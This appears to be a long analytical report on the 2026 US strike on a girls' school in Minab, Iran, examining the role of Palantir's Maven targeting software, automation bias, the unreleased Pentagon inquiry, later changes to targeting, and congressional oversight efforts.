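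It is also unclear which checks people skipped. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, describes formal target vetting as optional under American doctrine, meaning a commander can prioritise and strike a target without it. CENTCOM reviewed targets before the war, but it is not known whether it started formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

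If CENTCOM did vet the school and still missed the error, speed may have mattered less than the information the reviewers had. If it did not, somebody decided to skip that step, and investigators could ask that person whether confidence in Maven was a reason. People took shortcuts for expediency long before they had AI, and CNN's sources gave expediency as the reason for a closely related decision by commanders to bypass the warnings about old data.

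Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, gave the Los Angeles Times another explanation that has little to do with software. He said targeting had become a moribund career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. His explanation fits the earlier failures, although it could sound like a defence of his own project because he spent years promoting military AI. The school's entry was already wrong before Maven existed, and reviewers had repeatedly left it unchanged.

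### Whether the school would have been hit anyway

The case that software made no difference is stronger than much of the coverage suggests. The wrong label was old, and the United States had been preparing Iranian targets for decades. The Washington Post's investigation of 11 March drew on more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, including some who knew about AI's role in the Iran operations. It attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list, and such an error can occur without Maven.

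The strike also depended on somebody choosing the mislabeled building for the first morning. Planners had made Iran's navy a main objective, so even a much shorter target list would probably have included the base at Minab, but it is less certain that it would have included every building there. Planners might have kept the piers and the missile stores and left out a building marked as a factory. The school would then have survived the first day, and perhaps somebody would have looked at a recent picture before the second.

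This is speculation, but CENTCOM's old target lists could answer much of the question about AI's role by showing whether planners had marked the school for an opening strike before the command adopted Maven.

### What people said in March

On 18 March Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, published the first detailed argument that AI was not to blame. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with "aspects of the bombing campaign". Such people can explain how the United States normally builds a target list, but he does not say that any of them had seen the school's file or taken part in the inquiry.

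It says the compound "would have been" a deliberate target and that human reviewers "would have" looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. This wording describes the usual procedure, which helps us understand what should have happened. But that procedure evidently failed at Minab, and a description of it can't explain how it failed.

Albergotti attributes the failure to officials missing "subtle changes in satellite imagery", but the painted playground was not a subtle change. Later reporting does support his claim that people, rather than a program, created and kept the wrong record.

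Albergotti also compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have horrific accidents but far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Supporting that comparison would require a count of the military's mistakes with and without AI. Nobody has made one for Iran, and Shabibi found no sign in Somalia that early AI targeting had reduced civilian harm. Albergotti concedes that automation lets a military carry out more strikes, and could therefore make deadly errors "at scale".

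Commentators soon began to argue that people had been too quick to blame AI. The Guardian, for example, ran an essay headlined "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing".

The main source for Livingstone's article, published on 24 March, was Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones. He told her that the attack was "almost definitely a strike on the [given] coordinates" and that AI was not the main problem. According to Air Force Times, he had no inside knowledge of Minab. He was drawing on his experience with weapons that use cameras to find their targets, where software can misidentify objects in the images.

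Matviyuk was right about the coordinates, but the school's closeness to a military site, which he considered the main problem, mattered less than he suggests. The building was itself on the target list, so it would have been just as vulnerable across town if it had been listed the same way. He also said that nobody had updated the data, which is a better explanation.

His company always has a human operator make the final decision to strike, to keep its drones from hitting civilians. An operator watching a live picture might notice children in a yard. At Minab, people approved a position and a label, and the missile sent back no picture of the playground that could have led them to reconsider.

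Livingstone presented Albergotti's article as confirmation of Matviyuk's view, but neither account really confirms the other, because both rest on general experience of targeting. She also wrote that Albergotti's sources had pointed to stale data "fed to" Maven. Albergotti wrote that people failed to update the database used for targeting, but he didn't say that this record passed through Maven, which is the point most relevant to AI's role.

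### What Bloomberg's sources added in September

The officials who discounted the role of new technology in March did so without the standard intelligence review that would help establish what went wrong. In July, Cohen reported that leaders had still not ordered that review, according to three people familiar with the matter. It could trace how the old entry had reached the people who drew up the coordinates. Without it, officials could reasonably say they had found no sign of an AI error, but they could not have ruled one out.

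Bloomberg published its investigation on 18 September. Its sources were officials involved in the internal review, so they were better placed than Albergotti's to know what had happened to this target. They may have seen the school's records or heard what the staff told investigators. But they were anonymous, and outsiders could not read the document they described. Chennamkulath cautions that some details depend on these officials' accounts because the full investigation has not come out.

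They described a "cascade of preventable failures", including overreliance on AI, old intelligence, outdated satellite images and cuts to the staff who worked on civilian harm. EconoTimes reports that some CENTCOM personnel put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and that some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack.

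Erfan's headline for these findings, "Pentagon Blames AI", is wrong. The inquiry is unpublished, and even Erfan's article lists AI as the last of three failures that compounded one another.

The case against AI's involvement has also been overstated. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* states that the military's internal report denies that the technology caused the misidentification. But in its source, The New York Times, unnamed officials said only that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The Pentagon has not said whether AI was to blame.

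By 26 November, when Newsweek published its account, the standard explanation of the strike included reliance on AI. O'Connor calls the strike an example of "AI-linked miscalculation" and cites several media reports for its causes. The article adds no new source on the school. Its headline says that AI "betrayed" Trump's war, but the text says that not all the blame can be put on the technology. Former officials told Newsweek that AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

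The two experts it quotes on civilian harm speak about targeting in general. Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, says that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each package of intelligence. He adds that design flaws can cause outsized problems because software now combines so much of the intelligence. For example, a careless analyst might leave out the age of one record, but a program with that flaw could leave it out for every target on the list.

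Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". AI that copies what the military already does can make this kind of error happen faster. He said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. His account fits Minab, since staff reportedly expected Maven to catch old data and it did not.

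Newsweek also cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew, and no AI was involved. The comparison is a useful warning against blaming new software for haste and confusion. However, the Vincennes crew had to decide during a confrontation with enemy forces nearby, while the people who approved the school as a target were working from a plan.

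### Where Semafor and Bloomberg still disagree

Semafor's headline says that people, not AI, were to blame, while Bloomberg's investigation names AI as a factor. The two could both be right, because they mostly answer different questions. Albergotti denies that a machine misidentified the school, whereas Bloomberg's sources say that people trusted a machine too much. An officer who accepts a bad recommendation without checking it has made a human error, but the recommendation still played a part.

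Albergotti quotes Shanahan on the risk of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review", and asks whether reviewers can keep up as AI compiles targets faster, or will give in to pressure to approve them. He treats this as a worry about the technology in general, but Bloomberg's sources later said that something like it had already happened at CENTCOM.

Albergotti and Bloomberg still disagree about whether Maven helped choose the school. Albergotti says fixed sites like this one come from a list that people have compiled over decades, while Bloomberg reports that Maven recommended the school. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight because they were describing this specific strike, although it is still unclear what the recommendation involved.

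The accounts also conflict on human review. If reviewers checked every target in the last day or two before the attack, as Albergotti's sources say they normally do, then somebody saw the school's entry and did not remove it. Bloomberg's sources describe compressed timelines and too much faith in the software, which makes it more plausible that the review was superficial or never happened. Neither article establishes whether the review took place or how thorough it was.

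Sources also disagree about whether more AI would have helped. Albergotti thinks that AI would have been unlikely to miss the school, yet Maven did not flag it. Software could probably have caught the error, but nobody had set up Maven to do so. According to Erfan, Palantir has since added a function that it says can "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed." The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that CENTCOM has also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Both changes support Albergotti's view of what AI can do. They also suggest that in February, Maven did not perform the error check that some officers relied on it for.

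The sources also have different interests. Albergotti spoke to former officials who had worked within the old system and to people who knew about Palantir's plans. If anything, one would expect the former officials to defend human analysts, so their willingness to blame the analysts makes their account somewhat more credible. Overreliance on AI could be a convenient explanation for Bloomberg's sources, because it shifts some responsibility from the officers who approved the target to a product and a work culture. But they also blamed staff cuts and bad intelligence, which reflects badly on the Pentagon's leaders.

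### Automation bias

If Bloomberg's sources are right, CENTCOM staff showed automation bias. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two types. In an *error of commission*, a person follows bad advice from a machine, as staff would if they trusted Maven's recommendations too much. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, as staff would if they relied on Maven to flag old data.

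In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert them to an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than students working without it. Many also followed the aid's advice when it was wrong, even though the gauges showed the correct information.

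More recent experiments have found the same tendency in trained professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from about 82 percent to about 45 percent, often accepting a wrong suggestion even while looking at the scan that contradicted it.

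In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more and levelled off among those who knew the most. If this holds for soldiers, the riskiest users may be those with just enough training to feel comfortable with the software. CENTCOM may have had many such users, because the number of Maven users more than doubled in the eight months before the war. But the study's participants were members of the public, and nobody has published how much training the Minab reviewers had.

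These studies make the officials' account believable. The radiologists had an easier task in one respect than an officer looking at a target list, because the evidence against the bad advice was already on the screen. An officer at CENTCOM might have had to ask for a recent picture to discover anything was wrong, and few people look for evidence against a recommendation they already trust.

Other differences make the results harder to apply to Minab. The volunteers worked alone, whereas several people are supposed to examine an American target. More reviewers could catch more errors, but each might also assume that someone else has checked. The experiments also used advice that was plainly contradicted by evidence the participants had, while the advice at Minab agreed with the official record. An officer who trusted it may have been trusting the DIA as much as Maven, as planners in 1999 trusted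 the CIA's identification of the embassy.

The strike is hard to attribute to automation bias because people also defer to official files, senior colleagues and other agencies. To isolate the effect of the software, researchers would have to show the same outdated entry to two groups of targeting officers, one using Maven and the other an ordinary database, and count how many in each group asked for a new picture. Both groups would need the same amount of time, so that haste is not mistaken for trust in the software.

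## The Pentagon's inquiry and the changes to targeting

Military investigators questioned service members involved in the strike and used their answers in findings that reached CENTCOM in April 2026. The findings are not public.

### From damage report to formal inquiry

After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. In the first two, they answer basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit its target and how much it destroyed. In the third, which the DIA almost always handles, they review all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike, and that their findings indicated the United States was responsible.

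Some officials probably knew sooner. PressTV reported that they knew within hours, but it is Iranian state media, so the report needs support from elsewhere. An American official gave AP a similar but more careful account, saying that when the news broke, the military knew it had carried out strikes in the area but needed time to verify Iran's claim about a school. Anyone with the day's strike list could have confirmed the strikes in minutes, but verifying the claim about the school required somebody to look at the building again.

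On 10 March a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. A day later Turse (2026), in *U.S. Military Fired Missile at Elementary School in Iran*, cited two officials about a preliminary finding that American forces had hit the school, and one of them blamed a "targeting error". Bowman and colleagues reported that the military had opened a formal investigation, which would take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. Hegseth announced a "command investigation" that month, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

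Wes Bryant, the former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, said in remarks relayed by The Jerusalem Post that the military typically opens a formal inquiry such as this one after determining that civilians were harmed and that its own forces may have been operating in the area.

### How a "15-6" investigation works

The inquiry is reportedly a "15-6" investigation, named after the Army regulation that governs it. A commander appoints an officer, who interviews witnesses, collects documents and writes findings. Each finding must have more evidence for it than against it. The officer can also recommend discipline or changes in procedure. The process is administrative, so it cannot convict anyone, but its findings can lead to a reprimand or a criminal investigation.

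The officer can order soldiers to cooperate, unless their answers might incriminate them, but normally cannot make a private company testify. Whether Palantir gives evidence may therefore depend on its contract or its willingness to cooperate.

The military may also have few records of its AI use. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that after American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official boasted that AI had helped identify the targets, but CENTCOM later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. If the command kept no better records in 2026, the investigator would have had to rely on what people remembered seeing on their screens.

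The commander who ordered the inquiry can approve its findings, change them or send them back for more work. Pentagon officials say they gave the Minab case to a general from outside CENTCOM, whom they have not named. But AP reports that CENTCOM commissioned the investigation and was reviewing its findings. CENTCOM, whose officers drew up the coordinates, therefore has considerable influence over what the inquiry concludes and when it ends.

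The regulation neither requires nor prevents publication of the result. The American inquiry into the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz was also a 15-6 investigation, and the military released a redacted version within seven months.

### What officials have acknowledged

Officials speaking anonymously have been fairly consistent since the first week of March. Trump has not.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Reported by |
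|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Unnamed officials | US forces were likely responsible | Reuters |
| 7 March | Trump | "It was done by Iran" | Turse |
| 8 March | Hegseth | "We're still investigating" | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 11 March | Trump, on the preliminary finding | "I don't know about that" | The New York Times |
| June | Trump | "Mistakes are made. War is nasty" | Crust News |
| Around the end of June | Trump | "I don't think it was us" | AP |
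| July | Unnamed officials | CENTCOM has had the findings since April | Cohen |
| July | Trump | "I don't think there can be a conclusive report" | Cohen |
| September | Unnamed officials | The US knew within hours that it was responsible | PressTV |

Trump's first statement came a week after the strike, at about the time the military's damage assessment pointed to the opposite conclusion. It is not known whether anyone had briefed him on the assessment. By June he could not claim to be unaware of the press reports, and his remark that nobody had done it "on purpose" makes sense only if American forces were responsible. He then went back to doubting that they were. He also said that he had not read the Pentagon's report, which evidently existed by then.

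Admiral Cooper has gone further than anyone else on the record. He testified that the incident at the school "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World. In using that word, he placed both events at the same time and place without saying that one caused the other. But he had also told senators in May that Minab was the only case of civilian casualties he knew of from the American strikes. That statement is hard to read as anything but an admission that an American strike killed the civilians there.

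The State Department has been less forthcoming. When the UN mission concluded in September that the United States had hit the school, the department said it did not consider the report credible, according to Crust News.

### The intelligence review that nobody ordered

By early July the DIA had still not begun the third stage of the damage assessment, because the Pentagon had not asked it to. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance. They disagree with another US official about the reason.

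The official said that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, because the case needed a body independent of any agency that might have played a part in the strike. The concern is reasonable, since the DIA supplied the old data and would have been examining its own mistake, but it does not explain why the DIA could not have given the general an analysis to consider as evidence. One of Cohen's sources said that both reviews could have gone ahead "if they chose to".

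That source thought the Pentagon was "in damage control". In 2025 the DIA had assessed American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without waiting for a request from CENTCOM, and its assessment contradicted Trump's claim that the sites were "obliterated". The White House was furious when the assessment reached the press, and the DIA's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. After that, it would not be surprising if the agency waited to be asked. The episode gives leaders a motive to avoid another review, but it is not evidence that they acted on it.

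CENTCOM also allowed only a handful of officers to see the details of the interviews. Secrecy can protect witnesses and stop them from matching their stories, but American forces were still bombing Iran, and their commanders could have used the information to avoid repeating the mistake.

### Why the findings are still unpublished

On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). He had described it as complex and promised to make the findings public. CENTCOM had received the general's findings at least two and a half weeks before 19 May.

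Officials have given several reasons for the delay since then. One told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. According to radio station WMAL's summary of NBC News reporting, officials also found the case unusually complex because the school was near an active IRGC missile facility. The first reason could justify some extra months, since investigators would have to trace decisions by people who had long since changed jobs. The second is weaker because, although the facility might complicate a judgement about the base as a whole, reporters took less than two weeks to establish from satellite pictures that the school had been walled off.

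In June, an NBC article that Reader Supported News reposted as *Investigation into Strike on Iran Girls' School May Never Be Released* reported that the Pentagon might classify the findings. A full account would probably include details of American databases and Maven that the military has good reason to protect, but the military could redact those details, as it did after Kunduz. Around the end of June, Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right".

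According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, and that it had been nearly finished for months. EconoTimes attributes the same plan to senior Pentagon officials. If this is right, the later part of the delay was political and had little to do with the difficulty of the case.

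The Pentagon has said publicly that the investigation is continuing. A 15-6 inquiry stays open until the responsible commander approves it, so that can be true even if there is nothing left to investigate. As of early December 2026, a month after the election, the Pentagon had not released the findings, given a date for releasing them, or formally accepted responsibility.

The military has responded much faster before. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained the strike in less than a month. The Jerusalem Post reported that Rachel VanLandingham, a retired Air Force lawyer who advised CENTCOM during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, told the BBC that the response to Minab "strikingly departs from the standard response". The Kabul case was simpler, involving one vehicle and a few hours of drone video, but the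 Pentagon could have accepted responsibility for Minab before explaining every failure behind it.

### What CENTCOM changed

CENTCOM changed how it selects targets without waiting for the inquiry to be published. Bloomberg reported the changes in September, and The Yeshiva World summarised them on 22 September. CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had together made dozens of changes to the Maven software. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use.

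The human procedures changed too. Staff must do more to review and update planned targets before a commander authorises a strike. They also use more open-source intelligence (public material such as maps, websites and social media) to see what civilians are doing nearby. The summary does not give the new rules, so it is unclear how recent a picture of the target must be or who has to look at it.

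People used to do some of this work. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the school before the strike, and it linked their absence to the staff cuts.

Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If Maven flags a school and an analyst takes it off one target list, the original entry will still describe a military site until somebody changes it separately. A warning recorded only in Maven could therefore be lost, as the analyst's 2019 note was.

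### What an AI check would compare

Neither CENTCOM nor Palantir has explained how the new check works, but a useful one would have to compare the target record with independent evidence. It could start by comparing old and new satellite pictures, as Albergotti describes. A new wall and a separate gate at a building listed as part of a base would be reason enough to alert an analyst.

The software could then search sources such as maps, business listings and local news, translate them, and compare what they call the place with the label in the record. It could also compare the label with the no-strike list and analysts' notes, if someone had connected them to the software.

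Almost any of these comparisons would have revealed the school at Minab. Air Force Times notes that the school was also active on social media. The clinic was newer and harder to find, but a check of Persian news could have found reports of its opening. If Defense One is right that targeting had become too fast for staff to verify DIA data against satellite imagery, automating that comparison would address the step that failed.

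An automatic check would also give a much more specific warning than the ones commanders bypassed before the war, which concerned only the age of the information. An officer would find it harder to explain ignoring a message that a public map shows a school at the target's coordinates.

Other sites would be harder to check. A village clinic may have no website, and an office looks much the same from above whether soldiers or civilians work in it. If a school moved into an old barracks without altering the outside, comparing images would not reveal the change. Public sources can also be wrong, and an enemy who knew about the check could add a false school to an online map to protect a missile store. An analyst would then have to decide, possibly in a hurry, which source to believe.

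False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are mislabeled civilian sites, and that the software flags nine of them. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, analysts will receive about 59 warnings, of which only nine are real. Checking 59 sites properly is far less work than checking 1,000, but a tired analyst who has just dismissed several false warnings might dismiss a real one too.

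### A safeguard or more of the same data

The main argument for using AI in this way is scale. Software could compare every record with new imagery each week, in peacetime as well as before an attack, and leave analysts to examine the discrepancies it finds. The Decoder describes AI as the intended remedy for the gaps the inquiry exposed.

The main objection is that the software would rely on the same data that misled people. This is true if the software reads only military files, which may all repeat the same old mistake. The objection is much weaker if the software uses outside material, because public sources had the correct information at Minab when the official record did not.

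A second danger is that people will stop checking targets the software has not flagged. Whether that matters depends on how many errors the software catches. In the example above, suppose that reviewers working without it would catch five of the ten errors. If the software catches nine and analysts act on every warning, only one error gets through even if nobody checks the remaining targets. If it catches only four, six get through, one more than without the software. CENTCOM has not published the share of errors the software actually catches.

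Past experience gives little reason to assume the figure is high. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting in Somalia more accurate, though recognising objects in images is a different task from checking a building's record.

The military is also moving more of its work into Maven. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the military's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. This should mean fewer notes are lost in unconnected tools. However, Maven now checks the target list it helps assemble, so a single fault, such as a database it reads incorrectly, could affect both the list and the check. Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor that such systems are deployed mainly to generate as many valuable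 targets as possible. Commanders who want a long list may not welcome a function that removes targets from it.

The Pentagon committed to Maven before it had the inquiry's findings. In March it made the software a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding, according to a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. The commentary criticizes the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike causes grave civilian harm.

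The new check is worth having and would very probably have flagged the school, but a flag could have saved the children only if someone had acted on it. Nobody has reported that Maven now blocks approval until a person resolves the flagged conflict. Without such a rule, an officer in a hurry could bypass the new warnings as easily as commanders bypassed the old ones.

CENTCOM could test the software by running it on the target lists from February, using only information available then. Analysts would count the schools and clinics it found, the ones it missed and the false alarms it raised. They would need to include sites other than Minab, because engineers fixing a system after a famous error will make sure it catches that error.

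## What Congress has asked and what it has been told

Within two weeks of the strike, Democrats in both chambers of Congress had written to Hegseth to ask what role AI had played at Minab and who had checked its output. By July none of their letters had received a substantive answer, according to ScheerPost's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026).

### The letters of March

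Forty-six senators signed a letter dated 11 March, which the Office of Sen. Peters (2026) has published in full. Some accounts date it as late as 17 March, possibly because some senators announced it later. Two did so on 16 March in *Heinrich, Luján Press Trump Administration for Answers on School Bombing* (Office of Sen. Heinrich, 2026).

The senators asked whether American forces had hit the school, what they had meant to hit, what level of command had authorised the strike, and whether a no-strike list existed before the war. They asked one question about AI's role in the school strike: "Were AI tools used in planning or executing these strikes?" They also asked how the military was using AI across the Iran campaign and what "human verification and redundancy policies" it had for judging "AI-generated targets". They requested a copy of the procedures and gave Hegseth until 18 March to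 reply.

The House letter followed on 12 March, and the Office of Rep. Jacobs (2026) has published it with all 121 signatures. Jason Crow and Sara Jacobs, who lead a congressional caucus on protecting civilians in war, organised it with Yassamin Ansari, an Iranian-American Democrat from Arizona. The signatories asked more specific questions about AI, including what part it played in "selecting targets, assessing intelligence, and making legal determinations", and whether any AI the military used was "subject to human review and at what point". They asked whether AI, including Maven, was "used to identify the Shajareh Tayyebeh school as a target" and, if so, whether a human had verified "the accuracy of this target". They also asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a possible war crime, and set a deadline of 20 March for answers.

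An official could answer some of these questions truthfully without saying much. If people formally nominate every target, the Pentagon could say it has no "AI-generated targets". If the school's entry was older than Maven, the Pentagon could say Maven did not "identify" the school. Neither answer would tell Congress whether Maven had shown planners an old record and made it look reliable. Representative Hillary Scholten made a separate request that was harder to evade. According to her office, she asked for a briefing on the intelligence behind the target and on whether "automated or AI-enabled targeting systems" had played any part.

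### Who did not sign

No Republican signed either letter. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania was the only member of the Senate's Democratic caucus who did not sign the senators' letter, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fetterman lone Senate Democrat not signing letter seeking answers* (2026).

Fetterman explained his decision on CNN the same day, in an interview transcribed in Mediaite's *Kaitlan Collins Asks Fetterman Why He’s the Only Democratic Senator Who Didn’t*. He called the strike a tragedy, supported an investigation and said an apology would be appropriate. He objected to the letter's first paragraph, where his colleagues described the conflict as a "war of choice", because he thought the campaign was right. He also complained that the "left media" paid more attention to the school than to Iran's killing of its own protesters.

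His other reason was weaker. He said events had "rendered moot" the letter because the Pentagon had agreed that it was behind the strike. The Pentagon had made no such admission; anonymous officials had described a preliminary finding. Even an admission would have left most of the senators' questions unanswered, since they were about how the strike happened.

Among Republicans, John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke most plainly. "I think we made a mistake," he told The New York Times on 10 March, and he called it a terrible one. In late April, Bateman and Pigliucci's *Weeks of silence over Iran school strike highly unusual* reported that the BBC had approached 15 Republican members, including the party's senior figures on national security committees, and that all of them declined to comment. Some may have been waiting for the inquiry, and others may not have wanted to contradict Trump, who had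 blamed Iran.

### What the Pentagon replied

The Pentagon initially responded to the House letter by saying that the incident was under investigation and that it would write to the members directly, according to NBC News' *Democrats ask Pentagon about Iran school strike and role of AI*. Bateman and Pigliucci saw two replies sent on Hegseth's behalf and found that neither answered any of the questions. In one, dated 2 April, the Pentagon told Democrats that an officer from outside CENTCOM's chain of command was investigating and that it would share the results once he had finished.

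On 7 April, Crow, Jacobs and Ansari called the response they had received "completely unacceptable" (Office of Rep. Crow, *Crow, Jacobs, Ansari Blast Unacceptable Response from DoD on Civilian Harm*, 2026). Officials also gave Congress several closed briefings on the war, where members asked about Minab. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the BBC that the officials had declined to comment because of the inquiry and had not admitted American responsibility. He called this "pathetic and completely inadequate".

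Officials can answer Congress while an inquiry is open, though they have reason to be careful about details. Five days after American forces attacked the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, when investigators had barely started work, the general in charge in Afghanistan told Congress that the attack was a "US decision made within the US chain of command". An open inquiry is an even weaker reason to withhold general information. The senators had asked for the procedures that staff use to check targets throughout the war, which existed before anyone investigated Minab and would have been the same whatever the investigator found.

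### Which questions about AI have answers

Most of what Congress has learned about AI in the strike came from the press. Admiral Cooper answered one question on the record in a video on 11 March, when he confirmed that American forces were using AI in Iran. Almost all the other information comes from unnamed sources.

| What members asked | What has come out | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
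| Did the military use AI in planning or executing the strike on the school? (Senate) | Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the site | What "recommended" meant; no official has confirmed it |
| Did Maven identify the school as a target? (House) | Military records listed the building before Maven existed | Whether Maven moved the old entry onto the list for the first day |
| Did a person verify the target? (House) | Commanders approved strike lists despite warnings about old data | Whether anyone looked at this building before the attack |
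| At what point does a person review what AI produces? (House) | Cooper said that people make the final decisions | What they check before deciding |
| Does AI help make legal determinations? (House) | One thinly supported report that Maven evaluates legal grounds | Whether it did so in Iran |
| What rules govern checks on AI-generated targets? (Senate) | CENTCOM had tightened its checks by September | The text of the rules, old or new |

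The most important unanswered question is about verification. Cooper's assurance, and David Petraeus's belief that a person made the final decision at Minab, are both about approval. An officer can approve a target without verifying it, and that is roughly what happened if the reports that commanders bypassed warnings are right.

### From AI to databases

Later letters covered more incidents. In April a group of senators listed Minab alongside an air strike on a highway bridge and an attack on a school and sports hall in Lamerd, which killed at least 21 people, according to their letter (Office of Sen. Luján, 2026). In early July, members of both chambers, including Crow and Elizabeth Warren, pressed Hegseth about the inspector general's findings on the weakened civilian harm programme.

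On 13 July Kirsten Gillibrand of New York led 25 senators in demanding the findings on Minab itself, as Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported. All 25 had also signed in March. The Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) has published their letter, which they addressed to Cooper as well as Hegseth. It had four demands, with a deadline a week away:

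- the complete, unredacted investigation, for Congress
- an unclassified version that the public could read
- a plan of specific corrections to prevent another such strike
- a briefing on the investigation and the corrections

The letter does not mention AI or Maven. When the senators wrote it, the press had already reported the lost note of 2019 and the bypassed warnings, so they asked about databases that did not connect, the age of the intelligence and the number of trained targeting staff. Their closest question to AI was about "technical safeguards". These questions followed the evidence available at the time. Two months later, when Bloomberg's sources named overreliance on AI among the causes, the letter was still the senators' most recent joint demand. They would learn from the full investigation whether AI played a part only if the investigating officer had looked into how staff used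 Maven.

The deadline of 20 July passed without the Pentagon releasing the findings.

### Hearings

Lawmakers learned more from Cooper's public testimony than from any letter. In May he testified that Minab was the only case of civilian casualties he knew of, which is still the closest thing to an official admission. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) report that he also told Congress the investigation was complex because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. That description is questionable because, although the base was active, the school was no longer part of it.

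At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Gillibrand questioned military leaders about the strike and called for Hegseth's resignation. She and other Democrats then wrote to the committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, asking for a bipartisan investigation followed by a report and a public hearing, according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects press statements from members of Congress. The committee has published no such report. In the House, Democrats asked a Republican chair for a hearing on the war as a whole and complained that questions about its costs "remain unanswered", according to The Hill.

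### The attempts to impeach Hegseth

Ansari introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth on 15 April. The second article, as published by the U.S. Congress, accuses him of having "authorized, condoned, or failed to prevent" unlawful uses of force, and cites the girls' school in Minab as an example. The House sent her resolution to its Judiciary Committee, where it stayed. It had only 16 co-sponsors in July, according to Common Dreams' *‘An Abomination’*, even though 121 members had signed the letter she helped lead.

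Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who often opposes Trump, got further. He filed articles in September and an updated version on 9 November, a few days after his party lost the midterm elections. His resolution was "privileged", which meant the House had to deal with it within two legislative days. *‘He Was Very Effective at Killing Schoolchildren’* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the subjects of its eight articles, including the war in Iran, the bombing of boats off Latin America and Hegseth's disregard for laws meant to limit civilian casualties. AI is not among the subjects listed.

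Massie linked the school strike to the article on civilian casualties. He said that Hegseth had dismantled the office that keeps the military from hitting civilians, and that the strike was "the predictable and absolute result". He also said the fog of war was no excuse, because planners had had months to choose targets for the first day. He is right that planners did not choose this target in the confusion of battle. But his claim that the cuts to the office caused the strike is too strong, because the school's record had been wrong for years before them.

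Hegseth told reporters he was "not worried". On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles of impeachment to the Judiciary Committee (Kime 2026, *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth*). Members therefore never voted on the accusations themselves, and the committee had less than two months before the Congress ended and the resolution lapsed. Massie had already said he would not bring another (CBS News, *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*). Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and can try again once they take control (Popli 2026, *House Republicans Block Hegseth Impeachment, but Democrats Could Revive Effort in January*). A simple majority of the House is enough to impeach, but removing Hegseth would take two-thirds of the Senate.

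### What Congress can compel

The Pentagon does not have to answer a letter from members of Congress, but it does have to comply with a *subpoena*, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Committees issue subpoenas, and the majority party controls the committees. Republicans held both chambers throughout 2026, so the Democrats who wrote the letters could not force the Pentagon to hand over documents.

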